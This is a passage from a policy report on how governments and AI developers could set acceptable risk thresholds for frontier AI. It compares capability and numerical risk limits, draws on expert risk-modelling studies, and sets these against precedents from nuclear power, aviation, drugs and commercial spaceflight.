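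| US Joint Commitment, 2026 | Developer | Deadlines for audits, without enforcement |
| Britain | Nobody, in law | Voluntary testing |

On 30 November the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, questioned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about companies that use AI to improve AI. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute. The institute told him there was evidence that the practice was speeding up development, and that how far this would go was highly uncertain. Burnham called the day the start of "a new conversation about AI".

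Pressure for the government to set the acceptable level of risk is also growing in the United States. In September a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm wrote to Senate leaders asking that the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026). The coalition accepted that voluntary agreements had made companies more open, but only as far as the companies would allow.

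Hashim and colleagues compare three bills before Congress, all of which would create a new regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require a licence before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make models meet standards set by the government, and would place government evaluators inside the companies.

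The SAFE AI Act would also let officials limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities, a power that no company's framework gives to outsiders. Most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and several generations of models could appear in that time.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), a short policy document with no named author, proposes that federal agencies and national laboratories first define a common scale of hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and would be modeled on the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels used in laboratories. The agencies would test the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the leading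 companies to check the safeguards as engineers build each model.

A shared scale would fix some of the present system's faults. Two companies with equally dangerous models would face the same requirements, and neither could lower them because a rival had. But the nuclear categories depend largely on how much radioactive material a facility holds, which inspectors can measure, and on how that material harms people, which is well understood. An AI model has no comparable inventory, so the agencies would have to sort models by tests of ability, like the one that could not show whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed Anthropic's threshold.

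## Frontier AI: proposals to state acceptable risk as a number

A risk threshold would state the danger to the public directly, as a likelihood and severity of harm, whereas a capability threshold does not specify how much danger a model just below it poses. Koessler and colleagues give an example of a risk threshold, under which an AI system must not add more than a certain number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage.

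### Risk first, abilities second

They argue that limits are meant to control deaths, injuries and damage, so an ability matters only so far as it can lead to these harms. A company that sets thresholds by ability alone may worry about a harmless ability or overlook a harmful one. It may also tolerate far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without noticing, because the two thresholds have no common unit. If it measured both risks in deaths or in dollars, it could set the same limit for each.

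Fixing the limit beforehand also makes it harder for a company to look at a risk estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable. Because the limit does not prescribe particular safeguards, regulators would not have to rewrite it whenever engineers found better ones.

The main difficulty is that nobody can estimate the risk well. There have been few incidents to learn from, and developers don't understand well why their models fail. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might misuse them. Tests of a model's abilities are much less uncertain than estimates of its risk.

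Koessler and colleagues recommend that a regulator, or failing that a company, first state how much risk is acceptable. Analysts would then work out which model abilities would push the risk past that level, and their findings would help to set capability thresholds. The company would rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. A risk estimate above the limit might oblige it to run more tests or notify its board or the regulator, but would not by itself determine the decision. Koessler and colleagues would give risk estimates a larger part in release decisions only if the estimates became more reliable.

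Koessler and colleagues accept that an estimate too unreliable to decide a release is also too unreliable to fix the capability threshold on which the release depends. They say that risk estimates should inform both decisions without determining either. A company that followed their advice could not guarantee that its risk was acceptable, but it would have to write down the assumptions that connect a capability to a harm, which others could then dispute.

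### From a yearly limit to a test result

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a government decides that an AI model may add no more than 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a cyberattack that blacks out a city for days. Ten groups a year attempt such an attack, and each has to complete three steps:

- break into the power company's office network, which 1 in 10 groups manage
- get from there to the equipment that controls the grid, which 1 in 100 of those manage
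- cause a blackout that lasts for days, which 1 in 100 of those manage

Without AI, the yearly chance of a blackout is

10 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that the model helps only with the second step, and raises the success rate there from 1% to p. It then adds

10 × 0.1 × 0.01 × (p − 0.01) = 0.01 × (p − 0.01).

To keep this at or below 1 in 1,000, p must be no higher than 11%. The capability threshold is therefore a success rate of 11% on the second step, which developers can test on a simulated network.

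The same calculation shows how strong the safeguards must be, which a capability threshold alone does not. A model that raised p to 50% would add about 1 in 200 to the annual risk, five times the limit, so the safeguards would have to stop about four in five attempts to use it.

The third step is the hardest to estimate because few groups reach it. The table shows what happens if the true figure is ten times higher or lower.

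| Chance of completing the third step | Yearly risk without AI | Success rate on the second step at which safeguards are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 11% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | None: even a model that always succeeded would be within the limit |

A tenfold error in one step can thus move the threshold from 11% to 2%, or remove it. A 2% threshold would also be very hard to test. By the rule of three, ruling out a success rate above 2% takes about 150 attempts without a success. Even groups without AI, whose success rate is 1%, would probably succeed at least once in 150 attempts.

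A model can also use up the allowance without making anyone more skilled. If it makes attacks so cheap that 100 groups a year try instead of 10, the yearly chance of a blackout rises to 1 in 1,000, and the threshold for the second step falls from 11% to 1.1%. Testers cannot learn from examining the model how many groups will attempt an attack.

### Which baseline?

The example counts only marginal risk. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer this measure when AI worsens an existing danger. They would state the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. But whether a model passes depends on the baseline. Suppose a rival's model already lets attackers complete the second step 20% of the time, and a new model would raise this to 29%. The new model passes if it is compared with the rival's, because it adds 0.9 in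 1,000, but fails if it is compared with a world without AI, because it then adds 2.8 in 1,000.

Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. They warn that shifting baselines can hide a steady rise in total risk. Some European transport rules avoid this by requiring a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones.

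A fixed baseline would keep the rise in risk visible. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons uses one, comparing the help a model gives with the help available from tools in 2021. Companies would also have to share a single limit, or the increases in risk from each company would still add up.

### How low should the limit be?

Most regulators in other industries seem to have copied their limits from one another, according to Koessler and colleagues. Many of them set the limit for the risk to one person at 1 in a million a year. They agree much less about large accidents. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable frequency ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and the country.

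International shipping regulators tried to weigh benefits as well. They used company revenue to measure how much benefit aviation provides for each death it causes, and applied the same ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, since many of them, such as scientific advances, may not appear in any company's accounts.

The figure also depends on what the limit covers. American rules for rocket launches once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of debris, toxic gas and blast, but later replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three. Likewise, a government that set separate limits for cyberattacks and biological weapons would need to make each stricter than a single limit covering both. It would also have to choose a period, because a limit on the harm a model causes within a year would miss a weapon that took several years to develop.

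*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls for public deliberation on acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, and notes that no major jurisdiction has set them. It cites aviation's one-in-a-billion failure rate, which came from expert consensus, as a precedent. But the British regulators who derived that number started from a known accident rate for airliners. Some uses of AI, as the paper acknowledges, have no accident record.

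### First attempts at an estimate

Researchers have begun to put real estimates into such chains of steps, mostly for cybercrime, where some data exist. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Analysts choose an attack scenario, break it into factors and estimate the risk without AI. They then pick tests of AI ability, ask experts how a given test result would change each factor, and combine the answers. The result is an estimate such as a 10% chance that yearly damage will exceed $1 billion.

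In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues applied this to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For one of them, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, they approached 43 cybersecurity experts and recruited nine. The experts considered hacking tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they estimated how many attackers there would be if AI could do it, how often those attackers would try, how likely each step was to succeed and how much damage would follow. They gave a best guess, a range and their confidence in the range. They then discussed the results in a workshop and estimated again.

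This scenario alone required about 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play the roles of five different experts.

The estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios when attackers had the best AI of late 2025. It fell in the other two, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies. The researchers attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts, who often gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which lowered the average. The decreases may therefore be an artefact of the method.

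Human and simulated experts both judged the scenario about smaller businesses, so the researchers could compare their estimates. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied along the chain, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts'. A tenfold uncertainty, as in the blackout example, is therefore realistic even for a common crime. The human experts were also sometimes inconsistent. One estimated that a factor would be only a third as large with AI as without it, apparently having overlooked the baseline. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but think the models are useful for deciding which risks deserve attention first.

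Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to derive one minimum standard for all companies. They started from an estimate that cybercrime would cost the world about $500 billion a year without AI (plausible range $100 billion to $1 trillion). They then estimated that there would be about $68 billion of extra damage a year if anyone could use a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026. Their reference point was $1 billion, the amount of damage in California's definition of a catastrophe. To keep the extra damage below that amount, a company would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have if the model were public.

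Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves and left out any help that AI gives to defenders. Their main conclusion does not depend much on these choices. If defenders cancelled three-quarters of the extra harm from simple crime, the total would still be about $31 billion. The comparison with California's $1 billion figure is weaker, because that figure applies to a single incident, while nearly three-quarters of the estimated damage comes from phishing and other common crimes. Few people would consider a million small frauds the same risk as one disaster, even if they cost the same in total. The researchers acknowledge the mismatch and use the $1 billion only as a rough guide.

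They gave no number for biological weapons because the evidence was too limited. Making such a weapon takes physical laboratory work as well as information, and existing tests mostly cover the information.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts and finds no consensus on the best way to model AI risk, although the EU's code of practice tells companies to use "state of the art" methods. One option is a Bayesian network, a diagram that records how each factor depends on others and lets analysts update their estimates as evidence arrives. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends using these networks to combine several measurements into thresholds. They are useful when one step depends on another, but someone still has to supply a probability for each link.

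### Was nuclear power any different?

A common objection is that regulators cannot set a numerical limit for a technology with no accident record. At a workshop linked to the 2025 AI summit in Paris, some participants answered that nuclear power was also new when people first discussed thresholds for it.

They were right about the discussion, since engineers proposed numerical limits before anyone had completed a full risk assessment of American reactors. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its safety goals only after almost thirty years of commercial operation, and never made them binding. This history is a good argument for discussing numbers early, but a poor one for approving or blocking an AI model based on a number.

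Reactor analysts also had records of failed pumps and valves, but there is much less information about the steps of a cyberattack. Murray and colleagues point out that attackers publish little about their failures and that victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. The absence of attacks is only weak evidence, because thirty years without a particular kind of attack would still be consistent with a rate of up to one every ten years.

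### Attackers who adapt and models that change

Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor's core might be damaged. Jackson and colleagues argue that there is no such bounded list for a general-purpose AI system, which people can use for almost anything. Koessler and colleagues reply that a regulator can decide which harms count, as courts do when they hold people liable for only some of the consequences of their actions. The regulator could start with single events that cause large-scale harm and for which no other business that built on the model could be held responsible. Restricting the harms in this way makes the calculation manageable but leaves the other harms without a limit.

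Attackers are a harder problem. A valve does not look for another way to fail when engineers strengthen it, but a criminal who finds one route blocked will try another. If a group has two independent ways into a network and each works 1 time in 10, its chance of getting in is

1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19%.

Anterola and colleagues warn that a calculation with only one route understates the risk. Neither their model nor that of Murray and colleagues represents in any detail how defenders adapt. Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers would adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be true for a while, but it is a forecast about people's behaviour, so analysts would have to keep checking it.

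AI models also change within months. In late 2025 the best score on Cybench, one of the two sets of hacking tasks that Murray and colleagues used, was about 55%. By July 2026 models could solve about 93% of the tasks, and Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench as too easy. Murray and colleagues had partly prepared for this by asking their experts for estimates about abilities that no model yet had. But those estimates don't cover abilities beyond the hardest task in the set.

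A test score also depends on how much computation the tester allows. On a simulated attack against a company network, models did up to 59% better when given ten times as much computation, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. A threshold therefore has to specify the amount of computation as well as the score.

Ziosi and colleagues raise a different concern, that a numerical score can hide uncertainty and look more exact than it is. Murray and colleagues answer that describing risk in words is worse. They argue that a forecast of a tenfold increase in damage can be proved wrong, unlike a forecast of "significant" harm, and that experts who give numbers can see exactly where they disagree.

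This is a good reason to publish estimates, but it is less persuasive once a company has a limit to meet. Halving the estimate for each of five steps lowers the total by a factor of 32, and each change may look reasonable. Koessler and colleagues suggest having a different assessor estimate each step, so that no single assessor controls the total. They also say that regulators may have to make their own estimates. A safety margin would help too, but Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often leave one out, although the EU's code requires it.

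### Approval, insurance and simple triggers

Governments could avoid setting a general limit on risk by approving AI models one at a time, as the FDA approves drugs. A regulator could then accept more risk from a model that did more good. But drug trials can predict harm to later patients because a drug's side effects fall on the people who take it. Testing an AI model on 3,000 honest users would reveal little about the rare user who wants to cause a disaster. The FDA can also withdraw a drug, whereas a developer that has published its model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, cannot recall the copies.

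Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe an approval process that would keep a numerical limit. Developers would model the risk, independent experts would audit the work, and a regulator would compare the result with a preset limit before certifying the AI model.

Insurers, rather than developers, might supply a number for the risk. Carpenter proposed in 2026 that insurers should price hypothetical AI disasters. In principle, a policy that pays $1 billion for an event with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 should cost about $1 million a year, plus the insurer's expenses and profit. If insurers asked for $10 million, the price would not show whether they thought the event ten times as likely or were charging extra because they could not estimate its likelihood. Insurers also have as little data as everyone else, and less reason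 to be careful if they will never have to pay a claim. Still, a high quote would be useful evidence against a developer's claim that the risk is negligible.

A threshold can also be useful without being derived from a risk estimate. The lowest standard that Anterola and colleagues propose for cyberattacks is a simple trigger. Testers give a model a fixed budget and several attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. If the model completes the attack even once, its developer must strengthen its safeguards. No earlier model had done so, but in April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two attempts out of ten, and Mythos Preview later succeeded in six out of ten. Outsiders can repeat the test, and the trigger would remain valid even if the $68 billion estimate were wrong.

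This trigger also has faults. The researchers require the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that one lucky run can't set off the trigger. But with the method they chose, a single success meets this requirement, so it adds no protection. The trigger can also miss a capable model, because a model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of about one in four. More attempts would reduce this second problem but cost more. Since models have already crossed this lowest level, companies also need agreed triggers for more dangerous abilities, such as breaking into well-defended targets without human help.

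Touzet and colleagues found that none of the five industries they surveyed (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations) relied only on calculations of risk. All of them also had fixed requirements for events they considered unacceptable, such as aviation's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. AI developers could adopt similar rules, but would find it hard to prove that a model complied. An aircraft engineer can trace which parts a function depends on and add a second sensor where it relies on only one. AI developers train their models on data instead of designing them part by part, and cannot yet explain a model's behaviour well enough to guarantee that it will never do a particular thing.

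## What the cases share and where they differ

The table answers the five questions for each of the seven cases.

| Case | What people knew | Source of the level | Check beforehand | What experience showed | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | Thirty years of operation, one serious US accident | 0.1% of background risk | By calculation only | Core damage worldwide at about five times the US benchmark | More choice of metric for new designs, same objectives |
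| Aircraft systems | Accident rate of earlier airliners | A tenth of that rate, split among 100 failures | By analysis, not by flying | Some badly wrong assumptions | Stricter duties for makers, same number |
| Drugs | Results from a few thousand patients at most | Judgement of benefit against harm | Partly, in trials | Later safety events for 32% of new drugs | New warnings, a few withdrawals |
| Food additives | A handful of suspected carcinogens | Ban on any cancer risk | By animal tests | More carcinogens and smaller traces than expected | Exemptions and narrow readings |
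| Recombinant DNA | No known harm, little evidence | Experts' ranking of experiments | Containment yes, risk no | No harm seen | Most common experiments exempt by 1981 |
| Automated driving | Human crash rates | Comparison with a human driver | Behaviour yes, death rate no | Far fewer injuries at one company, deaths uncertain | Recalls, a freeway ban |
| Frontier AI | Test scores, no record of catastrophe | Developers' own judgement | Abilities partly, risk no | Too early to say | Looser commitments at some companies |

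Only drug regulators could observe harm in people before general use, and even they could observe only the more common side effects. Other regulators had to check indirect evidence, such as a calculation, a test on rats, a laboratory's air locks or a model's score. Experience has mostly changed designs, warnings and safeguards, and rarely the acceptable level of risk. Congress's standards for food additives (1958) and drugs (1962), the FAA's figure for aircraft systems (1982) and the NRC's health objectives (1986) are all still in place.

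A threshold can be judged by whether regulators still use it as intended and whether experience has shown that it permits or forbids the wrong things. By that test, aircraft and drugs have done best and food additives worst. The Delaney clause, which covers food additives, is the oldest of the seven, but the FDA spent decades trying to work around it, so a threshold's survival does not show that it is a good one. Automated driving and frontier AI are too recent to judge. There are too few cases to prove an explanation of the difference, but a case that fits an explanation badly can show that the explanation is incomplete.

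### Four explanations

Regulators who borrow a level from a similar technology do not have to argue from scratch about how much risk people accept. Concorde's regulators took theirs from existing airliners, and the resulting figure is still in use. Drugs fit the idea that borrowing makes a level last worst, because Congress borrowed no level from another technology in 1962 and its standard has lasted even longer. Borrowing helps with choosing a level but not with estimating a new design's risk, as Boeing discovered with the 787's battery.

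A threshold may also last better if the harms are small and easy to see, as they are with most drugs and cars, because regulators can then correct a mistake before it hurts many people. Reactors fit this description least. Core damage is too rare for one country to measure its rate well, and a few extra cancers near a plant would go unnoticed because 1 in 500 people die of cancer every year anyway. The NRC's health objectives have lasted largely because experience can hardly show them to be wrong, so their survival is not much evidence that they are right.

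Setting a risk level slightly wrong matters less if regulators can widen use in stages or reverse it, but being able to reverse a decision helps only if the law lets them do it in steps. California could bar Waymo from freeways without taking its cars off city streets. Food additives are also easy to withdraw, but their threshold has worked badly because the Delaney clause allows no intermediate step, such as a lower dose.

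The last explanation is that the rule provided for its own revision. NIH said from the start that it expected to change its guidelines on recombinant DNA, and it relaxed them quickly in light of new evidence about the hazard. Frontier AI fits this explanation worst. Developers can revise their safety frameworks whenever they like, but Anthropic and OpenAI have loosened theirs largely with competitors in mind. Being able to revise a rule is therefore valuable only if evidence about the risk drives the revisions.

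Officials look for harm from drugs and aircraft after they are in use and still have the power to act when they find it, an advantage that combines parts of these explanations. New technologies often lack either this monitoring or the power to act.

### Early ignorance and late entrenchment

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in Britain, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised favoring technologies and decisions that people can correct cheaply if they turn out to be wrong.

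Saccharin is an example of the late stage. People had used it for about seventy years when the FDA tried to ban it, and Congress stopped the ban within months. But regulators do not always lose their power as a technology spreads. The FAA grounded the American 787s when airlines were already flying them, because an airliner needs continuing permission to fly. A developer that publishes a model's weights, by contrast, gives up control immediately. The control that remains depends on the terms of release as well as on the technology's age.

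The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that people mostly discover what is dangerous by trying things and correcting their errors. A regulator who forbids any trial until someone proves it harmless also prevents the learning that would have made the technology safer. Wildavsky therefore thought societies should rely less on predicting dangers and more on their ability to recover from surprises.

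The RotaShield case partly supports him, because the vaccine's rare side effect was discovered only after wide use. Critics point out that trial and error requires society to survive the error in a condition to learn from it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this objection in 2002 about threats to humanity's existence, where there would be no second attempt. It also applies to smaller disasters that people cannot undo, such as the escape of a dangerous organism that spreads by itself. Trial and error also works poorly for harms that take decades to appear.

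Wildavsky's approach is reasonable for a drug or a car, where the first errors harm a limited number of people. For a technology whose first serious error could be its worst, someone has to judge the risk before the trial.

### What keeping options open is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed how to put a value on delaying an irreversible decision. Their example was whether to develop a piece of wild land, but the reasoning applies equally to a product that nobody can recall from the market.

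Suppose, with invented figures, that a new product brings benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. There is a 20% chance that it has a hidden defect, which would turn the second period's benefit into a loss of 70. Once the product is out, nobody can withdraw it. If the regulator will learn about the defect at the end of the first period whatever it decides, the expected values are:

- Release now: 10 + (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 70) = 4
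- Never release: 0
- Wait, then release only if there is no defect: 0.8 × 10 = 8

A regulator who compared only "now" with "never" would release the product. Waiting is worth twice as much as releasing it now, even though it gives up the whole benefit of the first period, because it avoids the loss. Fisher (1997) restates the model in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* and shows that the value of the information gained by keeping the choice open is never negative. A decision-maker who learns something useful can act on it, and one who does not can still make the original choice. The result does not depend on risk aversion, because the calculation uses plain averages.

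Waiting is not always best, however. If the chance of a defect were 5% instead of 20%, releasing now would be worth 16 and waiting only 9.5. Delay can also cause irreversible harm. OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of climate policy, where a government that waits for better science avoids spending money it cannot recover but allows warming that it may not be able to reverse. Similarly, patients may die while the FDA waits for another trial.

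The model also assumes that the regulator will learn by waiting. The OECD notes that delay gains nothing if it cannot reduce ignorance. If only use can reveal the defect, the regulator would know no more after waiting than before, and the expected value of release would then be (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 70) = −6. The regulator would therefore never release the product, and waiting would be worth 0, which is less than the 4 from releasing now.

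A small release can get around this. If a tenth of the users receive the product in the first period, the benefit is 1. If there is no defect, everyone gets it in the second period. If there is one, only a tenth of the loss occurs:

1 + (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 7) = 7.6.

Releasing a technology to a tenth of its users first is nearly as good as waiting would be if waiting revealed the defect. This is the best argument for staged deployment, but it needs two further assumptions. The first is that a tenth of the users is enough to reveal the defect. RotaShield's trials, with 10,000 infants, were too small to do so. The second is that the loss is proportional to the number of users. For a contagious organism, or a model that one malicious user could use to attack a whole city, a small release might do nearly as much damage as a large one.

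### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A developer might reply that it has calculated the chance of a disaster as far below 20%, perhaps one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) explain in *Probing the Improbable* that nobody should take such a figure at face value, because it is the probability of disaster only if the argument behind the calculation is sound. The argument could rest on a wrong theory, leave out something important or contain an arithmetic error.

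Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The calculation supplies only P(X | A), the probability of disaster given a sound argument. Suppose that this is one in a billion, that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. The total is

(1 in a billion × 0.999) + (1 in 1,000 × 1 in 1,000) ≈ 1 in a million.

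The true risk is about a thousand times the calculated one, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Reducing the calculated risk further would hardly change the true risk.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also cite studies in which hospital staff got the dose wrong about 1 or 2% of the time, even though a patient's life could depend on the right dose.

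The formula can be applied to the core damage frequency of 0.71 per million reactor-years that Areva calculated for its EPR reactor. Suppose that there is a 1% chance that the calculation is badly wrong (an invented figure), and that in that case the reactor is only as safe as the world's reactors have been, with 520 accidents per million reactor-years. The expected rate is then

(0.71 × 0.99) + (520 × 0.01) ≈ 5.9 per million,

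or about eight times Areva's figure. Someone who is 99% confident in the engineers should still not use their number.

Ord and colleagues were mainly interested in particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. A safety analysis for a collider at Brookhaven in New York State put the risk from one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion per year. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions of the same kind have not destroyed the Earth or other bodies in space. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in this reasoning that the experts had missed. People could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. In this case the conclusion still held after they corrected the argument, and their estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than 1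 in a trillion.

Such low estimates can lead to overconfidence. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist said in a talk that the chance of a black hole disaster at CERN's Large Hadron Collider was below 1 in 10⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that much confidence.

The method's weak point is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest part to estimate. If that chance were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total in their example would be only 2 in a billion. The formula therefore shows that someone who claims a very low risk has to defend their estimate of that chance as well as the calculation, but it cannot show that a risk is high.

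Developers can reduce the problem by supporting a conclusion with several independent arguments, so that a mistake in one does not invalidate it. For example, the later safety study for the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes would quickly evaporate, and showed separately that stable ones would already have destroyed certain dense stars. Ord and colleagues also recommend appointing a team of critics to attack the assessment, and checking whether the same method correctly predicts smaller and more common accidents.

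The correction matters much less for larger risks. If a sound argument gives a 10% chance of disaster, a small chance of error barely changes the total, and the estimate could be too high or too low. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which discusses catastrophic risks from AI, points out that the probabilities people claim for such a disaster are "very far from tiny". Ord and colleagues' argument is therefore most useful against a developer who claims that its model poses negligible risk.

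### Commercial spaceflight: limits on the ground, none on board

Governments can also decline to set any acceptable level of risk until there is experience of using the technology. The United States has done this for people who travel on commercial spacecraft, while setting strict numerical limits on the risk to people underneath them.

The federal regulation *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* (eCFR) sets the limits on the ground. A company may launch only if the expected number of casualties among the general public is no more than 1 in 10,000 for that launch and the risk to any one person is no more than 1 in a million. For people working at neighbouring launch operations, the limits are 2 in 10,000 in total and 1 in 100,000 for each person. Companies show compliance by calculation, as aircraft makers do.

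Because these limits apply to each launch, the yearly risk grows with the number of launches. A person exposed to the maximum risk from 100 launches a year would face a yearly risk of about 1 in 10,000, the level at which British regulators begin to treat a risk of death to the public as unacceptable. Head (2026), in *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris under new policy*, reports that Elon Musk wants SpaceX to launch its Starship rocket as many as 10,000 times a year by 2030. If every one of those launches were exactly at the collective limit, they would cause an average of one casualty a year.

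Until June 2026, the FAA let no more than 6,412 aircraft a year cross the outer parts of the areas where debris might fall. This limit gave it 95% confidence that debris would cause no fatal accident in 80 years, which implies a risk of a fatal accident of about 1 in 10 million per crossing. The FAA then removed the limit, though it still keeps aircraft out of the most dangerous parts. If ten times as many aircraft crossed at the same risk, the chance of a fatal accident over 80 years would rise from 5% to about 40%.

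The government is also revising how companies show they have guarded against accidents with many casualties. Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026) describes a proposal to replace a casualty calculation for some uncontrolled re-entries with evidence that the vehicle will break into small pieces. Comments are due by 9 December 2026. The proposals would not change the basic risk limits for people on the ground, but the US Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space* announces a major overhaul of the rules, planned for 2027.

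A 2004 law barred the FAA for eight years from writing safety rules to protect people on board spacecraft, with a few exceptions. Supporters call this a "learning period". Companies must tell passengers in writing about the risks and warn them that the government has not certified the spacecraft. The FAA can set requirements for the crew's training and health, because the crew's performance affects people on the ground. It can also restrict a design or practice that has caused a serious injury or come close to causing one.

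Congress has extended the period seven times, according to the dates in the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025). The first end date was October 2012. Congress moved it to October 2015, October 2023, January 2024, March 2024, May 2024, January 2025 and then the current date of 1 January 2028.

No passenger has died so far, but in 2014 Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up on a test flight, killing one pilot and injuring the other. The FAA could have made new rules in response but did not, and the accident investigators did not recommend any. By May 2025 this was the only catastrophic failure in 36 suborbital flights, a rate of 2.8%. With so few flights, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 8.

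NASA set an acceptable level of risk for its own astronauts before there was a flight record to base it on. A company that carries them must show by calculation that the risk of losing the crew is no more than 1 in 270. Confirming this by experience would take about 810 flights without a loss. SpaceX carries both NASA astronauts and tourists, but it has to meet a numerical limit only for the astronauts.

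The Alliance for Space Development, which campaigns for space settlement, defends the learning period by comparing it with the early years of aviation. It argues that companies will make spacecraft safer by flying tens, then hundreds, then thousands of times with passengers who understand the danger, and that regulators should forbid only practices that have proved unsafe. This argument is close to Wildavsky's view and is more persuasive for spaceflight than for most technologies, because few people are exposed, they have agreed to the risk, and the harm from a crash does not spread.

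But experience has come slowly, with only 51 commercial flights carrying people in the first 21 years, and nobody has said how many would be enough. Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026) notes that the FAA's signs of the industry's readiness for regulation have no measurable criteria. In 2023 both the FAA and the RAND Corporation thought the learning period could end. In April 2025 an industry committee replied that the industry was still at an early stage and had no urgent need for a new framework. Companies were meant to use the learning period to agree on voluntary standards, but the FAA found progress "not as advanced as expected".

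As of November 2026, Congress has not decided whether to extend the learning period again. In 2024 the FAA expected to have final rules in force by about April 2028 if the period ended in January 2025. If it ends in January 2028 instead, the same interval would put final rules in 2031. If a crash killed several passengers before then, the FAA might have to write rules in a hurry, which an orderly learning period should have prevented.

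Even the United States, which chose to learn from experience before setting risk limits, did not apply that policy to bystanders. Congress let passengers accept an unmeasured risk for themselves, but people who live under a flight path have not accepted it.

### Rules that schedule their own review

A regulator can also set a provisional level and commit to revising it. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American programmes that do this. To qualify, a programme had to both commit in advance to reviewing its rules and gather new evidence for that review.

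Reviewing old rules is a popular idea. Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton all ordered agencies to do it. McCray and colleagues found 32 federal schemes for reviewing rules, but only five met both conditions:

- air quality standards
- aircraft safety
- drug safety after approval
- nutrition advice for people
- nutrition standards for animals

More than half of the 32 failed an earlier test, because the researchers could not confirm that the review had happened or because it did not change anything substantial. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, with no sign that any agency had kept them. In a few other schemes, agencies changed rules without studying their effects. The highway safety agency, by contrast, published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no rule that it had changed as a result. The survey was exploratory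 and relied partly on informal enquiries, so it may have missed some reviews.

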